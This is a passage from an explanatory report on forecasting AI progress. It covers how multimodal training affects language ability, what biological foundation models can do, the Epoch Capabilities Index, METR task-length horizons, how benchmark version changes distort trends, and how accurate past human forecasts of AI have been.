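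They attribute the damage to the captions, whose language differs from that of ordinary web pages. In a comparison of three sets of captions, the sets least like web text did the most damage. Three sets is a small sample, but the result with video, which had no captions, also supports their explanation. All the multimodal models were still slightly worse than the text-only model at predicting a collection of notes unlike their training text.

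Some combinations of data helped more than additional examples of the task. Tong and colleagues trained a model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images. It did worse than models trained on only 20 billion tokens of such questions and answers, plus 80 billion tokens of either plain text, video or captioned images.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, also found that language skills did not decline when images were added to training. They trained each model on 250 billion text tokens and between 0 and 75 billion tokens of images with text. The largest model's average score on 16 text benchmarks was 44.8% with no images and 46.0% with the full 75 billion tokens. Intermediate amounts gave 45.5% and 45.2%, so there is no sign of harm and at most a slight benefit.

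The clearest benefit was in spatial reasoning. The models trained with images did better on puzzles about mazes and maps, even when the puzzles were entirely in text, and the advantage grew with model size. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because scores varied between checkpoints. On SpatialEval, the benchmark that contains these puzzles, the largest text-only model scored 40.3% at the second-to-last checkpoint and 36.0% at the last, where the model trained with the most images scored 41.4%.

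The multimodal models matched the text-only models' scores but used more compute. Wu and colleagues estimate that adding 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens raises the total compute needed to reach a given text loss by 17%. The compute spent on text falls to about 90% of what a text-only model needs, but the multimodal tokens add 30% to that amount (0.90 × 1.3 ≈ 1.17). Images can therefore replace a little text, but not enough to solve a text shortage.

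### Why the studies disagree

The three studies trained models to do different things. Wu and colleagues trained theirs to predict only text, so the models could read images but not produce them, while the other two teams trained models to do both. When Khandelwal and colleagues looked at the two skills separately, they found that text helped models understand images (v = +0.40) but hurt their ability to generate them (v = −0.72). Their results for understanding therefore fit reasonably well with those of the other studies.

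The findings on image generation still conflict, since Tong and colleagues found that adding text improved it. The two teams represented images differently. Khandelwal and colleagues turned each image into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 131,000, which their model predicted one after another, like words. Tong and colleagues represented images with the output of SigLIP 2, an existing vision network trained on captioned images, and their model learned to generate images by removing noise. SigLIP 2's representations may have been easier to connect with language because it had learned from captions.

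That doesn't explain why images did so little harm to text in the Meta study, because the result was similar when the model received raw pixels. A likelier explanation is that text and images had separate parameters. Tong and colleagues gave each modality its own sub-network in every layer, which lowered text perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1 in one comparison. In their mixture-of-experts models, which had 256 experts, most experts came to specialise in text. Khandelwal and colleagues used 16 experts per layer, plus one that was always active. Their models sent text and images to the same experts in almost the same proportions, so the two modalities competed for the same parameters.

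The training data differed too. All the image data that Khandelwal and colleagues used came with captions, and captioned images were the kind that hurt text performance in the Meta study. Changing the experts and the captions in separate experiments would show how much each matters.

The studies also differ on how to divide additional compute between model size and number of tokens. The table uses each study's fitted exponents to show how much the best value of each would grow with ten times the compute.

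| Study | Data | Growth in model size | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text, images | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Audio | 4.2 times | 2.4 times |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Text | 3.0 times | 3.4 times |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Images | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Text | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |
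| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Images | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |
| Wu and colleagues | Text | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Wu and colleagues | Images with text | 4.2 times | 2.4 times |

In the Meta study, the need for image data grows faster than the need for text data as models get larger. For dense models, Tong and colleagues calculate that the ideal ratio of image data to text data rises 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. A developer would then have to train too little on images or too much on text. Using a mixture of experts narrows the gap between the two growth rates, as the table shows.

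Neither of the other studies found that images need so much data. Part of the difference may arise because Khandelwal and colleagues count all of a model's parameters, while the others count only the active ones. The audio result is also unsettled, because an earlier study of dense audio models found that the number of tokens should grow faster than the model, the opposite of what Khandelwal and colleagues found.

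Khandelwal and colleagues warn against treating their constants as universal, because a different way of splitting images or sound into tokens could change them. Forecasting a commercial model from its compute would therefore also require knowing its design and data mixture, and companies seldom publish either.

### Can unfamiliar data give a general model new abilities?

Robot navigation provides a small test of Steinhardt's idea. Tong and colleagues gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written out as text, and trained it to predict what the camera would see next. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of ordinary video planned routes better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. In mixtures totaling 200 billion tokens, performance was already competitive when just 1% was navigation data, and raising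 that share barely helped.

General training had apparently taught the model most of what it needed to know about how scenes change as a camera moves. This is encouraging for developers who want to add a modality with little data, but a robot's camera produces ordinary video, so the model could draw on plenty of related training data. Network traffic and brain scans have much less in common with web pages and films, and a model might need far more than 1% of such data to learn anything useful.

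General models can also be trained on less familiar data, such as measurements of gene activity in cells. For C2S-Scale (2025), Google and Yale University trained Google's language model Gemma on data from more than 50 million cells, writing each cell as a "sentence" that lists its genes from most to least active. The model predicted that the drug silmitasertib would help the immune system recognise tumour cells, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug combined with a low dose of that signal increased antigen presentation, the display of protein fragments that immune cells recognise, by about 50%.

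This shows that a language model can learn from a kind of data that few people can read. But the evidence is a single prediction confirmed in cultured cells, and the extra training made the model more specialized.

Other biological models are trained from scratch and cannot hold a conversation. Evo 2, a 2025 model from the Arc Institute and its partners, has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The institute reports that Evo 2, without specific training for the task, was over 90% accurate at telling harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

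EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 on the sequences, structures and functions of 2.78 billion proteins, using nearly twice Chinchilla's training compute. The company used the model to design a fluorescent protein that worked in the laboratory and shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. Both models support Steinhardt's claim that training on unfamiliar data can produce abilities that people lack, but they don't show that a general model would gain the same abilities if its training data included such data.

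A general model can also use a specialist model as a tool. Researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described one such system, the Virtual Lab, in 2025. In it, copies of GPT-4o planned the design of nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) against the virus that causes Covid-19, using an earlier ESM model and a version of AlphaFold to propose and check changes. Two of the 92 designs the researchers tested bound better to recent variants of the virus. GPT-4o contributed the planning and the code, while most of the knowledge of proteins came from the tools.

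Using a specialist model as a tool avoids much of the competition described above, because the specialist keeps all its parameters for its own data and its developers can improve it without retraining the general model. However, the general model receives only the tool's output, such as a predicted structure or a score, so it cannot explain any new concepts the specialist has formed or combine them with knowledge from other fields. Steinhardt's more surprising prediction, of a single model with its own intuitions about genes as well as a command of language, depends on training one model on both genetic data and text.

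For many practical purposes the difference matters less, since a user who wants a working protein can get one either way.

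## How far can trends in test scores and task length be extended?

Over the past year, extrapolating from past scores has worked well for an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score rose by 17 points in 13 months, and a forecast based on the earlier trend was about three points too low. Over three years, however, plausible rates of progress give forecasts of task length that differ more than tenfold. Most of the evidence comes from software, mathematics and reasoning, and much less comes from visual and physical tasks.

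### Why single benchmarks make short trend lines

When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated, according to QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI rounds the score to 98% in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

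In July 2025, even the best score was close to zero, so a forecaster had almost no trend to extend. By September 2026, the best score could hardly rise any further.

The test also changed in between, when Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 problems, down from 50. The release was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These corrections could explain some of the rise, but not most of it.

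### How an index joins many benchmarks

A capability index gives each model one number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

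The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 5. The easy one has a difficulty of 1.5 and the hard one 3.0. The first three capabilities are published estimates, and the last two add one and two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured.

| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 62% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 82% | 0.3% |
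| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99.7% | 15% |
| One year later | 3.20 | 99.98% | 73% |
| Two years later | 3.75 | about 100% | 98% |

The easy benchmark separates the first two models and the hard one separates the last three. GPT-5 has a measurable score on both, so its scores show how much harder the second benchmark is. When enough models have measurable scores on more than one benchmark, researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

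Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. An algorithm adjusted the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores close to the real ones. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, they fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1.

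The resulting trend doesn't depend heavily on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also checked whether companies had inflated their scores by training for particular tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

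Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult the newest benchmarks are, because most models still score near zero on them. The index also combines different skills into one number, and the choice of benchmarks determines which skills count. The benchmarks include a few visual tests, such as answering questions about videos, but none designed to test audio, so trends in the index mainly reflect ability in text, code and mathematics.

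### The forecast for October 2028

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, three years of growth from GPT-5's 2.65 would reach 4.30. Ho and colleagues forecast about 4.4 by October 2028, which matches growth at the same rate from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

To give this number a meaning, they converted it into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models:

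time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

The paper doesn't state the formula's unit, but it must be minutes, because the formula gives 181 for GPT-5 and METR measured about 137 minutes. The table converts the forecast into 40-hour working weeks and 168-hour calendar weeks.

| Assumption | Capability | Minutes | Working weeks | Calendar weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years at 0.45 units | 4.00 | 26,000 | 11 | 2.6 |
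| Three years at 0.55 units | 4.30 | 80,000 | 33 | 7.9 |
| Published forecast | 4.40 | 115,000 | 48 | 11 |
| Three years at 0.67 units | 4.66 | 301,000 | 125 | 30 |

Ho and colleagues report a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. Their range matches the calendar weeks in the table, so they seem to have counted 168 hours to the week. This is misleading because the horizon measures human working time, and nobody works around the clock. Their central figure doesn't match, since a capability of 4.4 gives 11 calendar weeks. In working time, the forecast is close to a year of one person's labour, far more than most readers would take "17 weeks" to mean.

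The paper also gives two doubling times for the horizon, about 5 months in the text and about 4 in a footnote. The footnote is right, because an increase of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6, or a doubling every 4.1 months. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 440-fold with a 4.1-month doubling time and about 150-fold with a 5-month one.

These conversions assume that the line continues far beyond the data. The longest horizons available when Ho and colleagues fitted it were a few hours, and the forecast is for nearly 2,000 hours. A small error in the slope of 3.69 would therefore change the forecast a lot.

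The forecast also assumes that the causes of past progress continue. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). At 0.3 units a year, capability would reach 3.55 after three years, and the formula gives a horizon of about two working weeks. Slower growth in compute could therefore change the forecast greatly, and so could faster progress if AI systems took over more of the research.

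### How the forecast has done so far

Epoch AI rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 23.8 points, and the forecast growth of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The table compares this forecast, starting from GPT-5's release, with the values Epoch AI has published since and its later score for GPT-6 Astra.

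| Record-setting model | Release | Forecast | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 164.1 | 167 |

Progress has been slightly faster than forecast. The upper end of the confidence interval, 0.67 units a year, corresponds to about 16 points a year. That rate gives a forecast of 167 for September 2026, the same as Astra's score. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data, which can change older models' scores.

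Epoch AI's own trend line did a little better on Astra. Using data from 1 September 2026, two days before the model's release, it gave 165.3 for the release date, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. But this was a short extrapolation, because the line used record-setting models up to June.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between June and the end of August, while the trend line rose to 165. A forecaster checking in late August would have seen a best score 2.5 points below the trend and might have concluded that progress was slowing. The best score rises only when a new model beats it, so it can fall behind a smooth trend line and then catch up in a single release.

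### When the trend itself changes

An earlier forecast would have done much worse. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models that didn't use long chains of reasoning, and by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Extending the slower trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but the actual score was 162.5. That difference is almost as large as the one between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

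The estimated size of the change depends on where the analyst places the break. In another analysis, Epoch AI places the break in April 2024 and finds that progress accelerated from about 8 points a year to about 15.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how well eight kinds of curve predict results. Researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a date, measured its errors on later models, then moved the date forward and repeated this. The main comparison was over six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models did best on the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

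Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well, so it is unclear whether progress is now steady or still accelerating. The longest comparison covered 12 months, so it is little help in choosing a curve for a three-year forecast.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Extending the faster trend to tasks without clear right answers would be risky.

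In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months when the data had a moderate amount of noise. But it also raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when the true rate stayed constant. An apparent break in the index is therefore a reason to look for other evidence before changing a forecast.

### How METR measures task length

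The time horizon has a more concrete meaning than an index value. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It estimates the time for tasks that lack reliable human times.

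METR then connects the AI model to tools and runs it six times on each task. It checks for runs where the model cheated, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.6 (about the average in METR's data), the model has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

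A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

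METR compares models with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, because its tasks require little background knowledge. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, so a time horizon of eight hours would not mean that a model could replace an employee for a day.

### How fast have task lengths grown?

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. That March, it corrected a statistical mistake that had raised some recent values by up to about a fifth. The UK AI Security Institute later used METR's 80% horizons to estimate a doubling time of 4.2 months.

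The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time chosen. In one year, the horizon grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. After three years, the growth is about 35-fold, 500-fold or 5,000-fold, respectively.

The newest measurements can't show which rate is right. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a reported horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models still succeed on more than half of the longest tasks, so the task length at which their success rate falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data.

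Suppose a model completes 60% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the test. If β is 0.6, the formula gives a horizon of 26 hours, but if β is 0.3, it gives 41. A few successes or failures on long tasks can change β, the fitted slope, by that much. More accurate estimates would require more long tasks, and paying several professionals to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

The capability index is only a rough substitute for measured time horizons. According to Aigazine, Epoch AI used it to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's January table listed 5.3 hours, which would still be 4.3 hours after a 20% correction. The change in METR's tasks may explain part of the difference, but an error of this size equals several months of progress.

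### Do other kinds of task follow the same trend?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume the same β as for its own tasks, so the individual results are uncertain.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Growth |
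|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Self-driving | Measured separately | Doubled about every 20 months |

In visual computer use, a model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. The horizon for these tasks was about two years behind the horizon for software and reasoning. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have been one reason, because the OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks, reported them in 75% of the failures it examined. If they were the main obstacle, more accurate clicking could have produced rapid progress. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up.

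A fast trend in one field may not extend to another. Self-driving, for example, has improved at a rate of 0.6 doublings a year, so a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years. A field with a doubling time of four months improves tenfold in just over a year.

METR concluded that clip length was not a suitable basis for measuring time horizons on video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this small decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a model that answers a question about a long film hasn't necessarily done a long task. METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions, counting only the length of the relevant parts of each video, and found little or no relationship between that length and difficulty.

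Newer results show that models have become much more capable at computer use, but the results don't extend METR's series. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These times measure how long the models worked, but calculating a time horizon requires knowing how long people take. OSWorld 2.0 is also not the version that METR analysed.

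Tests of physical tasks are at an earlier stage. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has introduced a preview benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The models practise ten household and industrial tasks, then attempt them in scenes with different rooms and lighting. The results could eventually show a trend for general-purpose models, which METR's self-driving data cannot. METR's comparison included no audio tasks, so it gives no basis for applying the same doubling times to speech or music.

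### What happens when the test changes?

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that changing the version of a test can break a trend even when the models improve steadily. The preprint covers records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Seven of the systems had time horizons from both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's tests.

On a logarithmic scale, a straight line relating the new values to the old ones had a slope of 1.206, so a doubling on version 1.0 corresponded to a factor of 2^1.206 ≈ 2.3 on version 1.1. If a horizon doubled every four months on version 1.0, it would double every 3.3 months on version 1.1 with no change in the models. This difference may explain some of the apparent acceleration between METR's estimates of four months and 89 days, although the estimates also cover different sets of models.

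With only seven systems, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true difference could be very small. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 systems. METR publishes the two versions as separate series, so the problem arises mainly when a forecaster combines them or compares their growth rates directly.

The choice of scale can matter too when comparing tests. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 when he used the logarithm of the odds, which suggests that MMLU-Pro shifts every model down by a similar amount on that scale. The slope was 1.31 when he used raw percentages. A forecaster who joins the two tests therefore has to choose and justify a scale.

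Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his records came from METR, though this partly reflects how he selected the records. These 52 results share tasks and methods, so an error in those methods could affect all of them. They are therefore weaker evidence than 52 independent results would be.

Researchers can reduce the error that benchmark version changes introduce into an index by treating each version as a separate benchmark with its own difficulty and slope. They then need to run enough models on both versions, preferably models with a wide range of abilities.

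### What a trend forecast must state

Costa gives six requirements for a defensible forecast:

- The forecast defines exactly what it predicts and which systems count.
- It names the benchmark and version, and explains how to connect results if the version changes.
- It specifies the model, harness, tools, scoring method and amount of computing allowed at answer time.
- It identifies the data behind the claimed relationship and explains how the forecaster handled missing results.
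- It shows where the measurements came from and whether independent groups have repeated them.
- It includes a backtest with rules fixed in advance.

A forecast based on Epoch AI's trend could meet most of them. The forecaster might give a 90% probability that a model setting a new record on the index around 1 January 2027 will score between 166 and 176. They would name the data used, which Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, and state the assumption that the straight-line trend since September 2024 continues. They would also explain how to adjust the result if Epoch AI changes the benchmarks or the scale.

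The forecaster could then convert the index value into an expected score on a particular test, using the curves that Epoch AI publishes for each benchmark.

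## How accurate have human forecasters been?

People forecasting AI a year ahead have recently done fairly well on benchmark scores and worse on effects outside the laboratory. In a survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was off by less than a point, but the median revenue forecast for AI companies was about half the true figure. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated progress. All these track records are short because few forecasts can be checked yet.

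### Collecting and scoring forecasts

Like any capability forecast, a survey question needs a test and a date. For example, forecasters might predict the highest score reported by 31 December 2025 on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. When asked for a number, they usually give a median, meaning they think the result is equally likely to be higher or lower. They may add a range that they are 80% sure contains the result. If their confidence is justified, about 80% of such ranges will contain the actual result.

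A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score. For one yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Exaggeration doesn't pay. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and one who says 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

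Some forecasts come from surveys that question people once, and others come from panels that question the same people repeatedly. Open platforms such as Metaculus let anyone forecast and revise their answers. Researchers also recruit superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics. Organisers often combine forecasts by taking the median, because one extreme answer hardly affects it. For example, the median of 30, 35, 40, 45 and 95 is 40, while the average is 49.

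### A survey about 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran its survey around the end of 2024. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
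| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Two rows have a second starting value because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

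Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts mostly good, except the one for Cybench. But it made that judgment when the OSWorld result was listed as 66.3%. The result was later corrected to 72.6%, which means the OSWorld forecast missed by more than the SWE-bench Verified forecast did. The FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck, because it combined errors in opposite directions. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 was announced and about 10% too high among those who answered afterward.

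Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened. Many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help in creating such a threat. The average Brier score on these three questions is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time.

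Similarly, the 80% ranges contained the true score 81% of the time on average across the five benchmarks, but contained the true revenue only 58% of the time. Each question received valid ranges from fewer than 150 people.

The AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, so the respondents were far from a cross-section of experts. Of the 73% with professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had at most five years of it. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This was a young group that expected fast progress, so its accuracy in forecasting one year of benchmark results is weak evidence of what other experts would have predicted.

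Within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later.

### Earlier forecasts and expert panels

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on MMLU and MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. They greatly underestimated progress on both. They underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts did so by even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

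A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what later happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
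| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Here the experts did better than the superforecasters, the reverse of the result in Steinhardt's contest. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

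Across the 38 questions that had come due, on subjects from AI to nuclear weapons, individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still didn't beat extending the trend. The simple rules benefited from the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would be a poor rule for AI benchmarks, which change faster.

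It is less clear that forecasters on open platforms underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

The institute now runs a continuing panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

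In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The 2026 forecast amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five.

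A forecast about METR's time horizons also looked too low within weeks. In a survey in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

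Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over that period implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. At the newer estimate of 4.2 months, the horizon would have reached about six hours. The experts were even more cautious about an eight-hour horizon, giving it a 50% chance by 2030. Starting from Mythos Preview's level, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

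### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people during 2027. The group later graded its own predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each predicted quantity had moved relative to the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

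The scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score rose only from 72% to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. Most of the scenario's descriptions were accurate, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. The leading companies were closer together than forecast.

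The group arrived at 65% by averaging over categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, which the group considers less informative about the pace of AI progress. The result for time horizons also depends on the choice of curve. They grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the group's model, but at 66% of the pace shown in a graph it had published with an error.

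At 65% of the forecast pace, the events predicted for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months after publication is December 2027. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a constant pace, however, and by spring 2026 its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that progress in AI coding had been faster than the group expected.

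### Predictions for 2026

The AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The survey's questions cover all of 2026, so the forecasts can't be fully scored until the year ends. One question also became a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Traders in that market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave about even odds that the doubling time would be under four months.

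Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who came third in the first survey, has already scored some of her forecasts for 2026. In January she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. The table gives her assessment as of 13 August, from her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
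|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the new game Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not yet |
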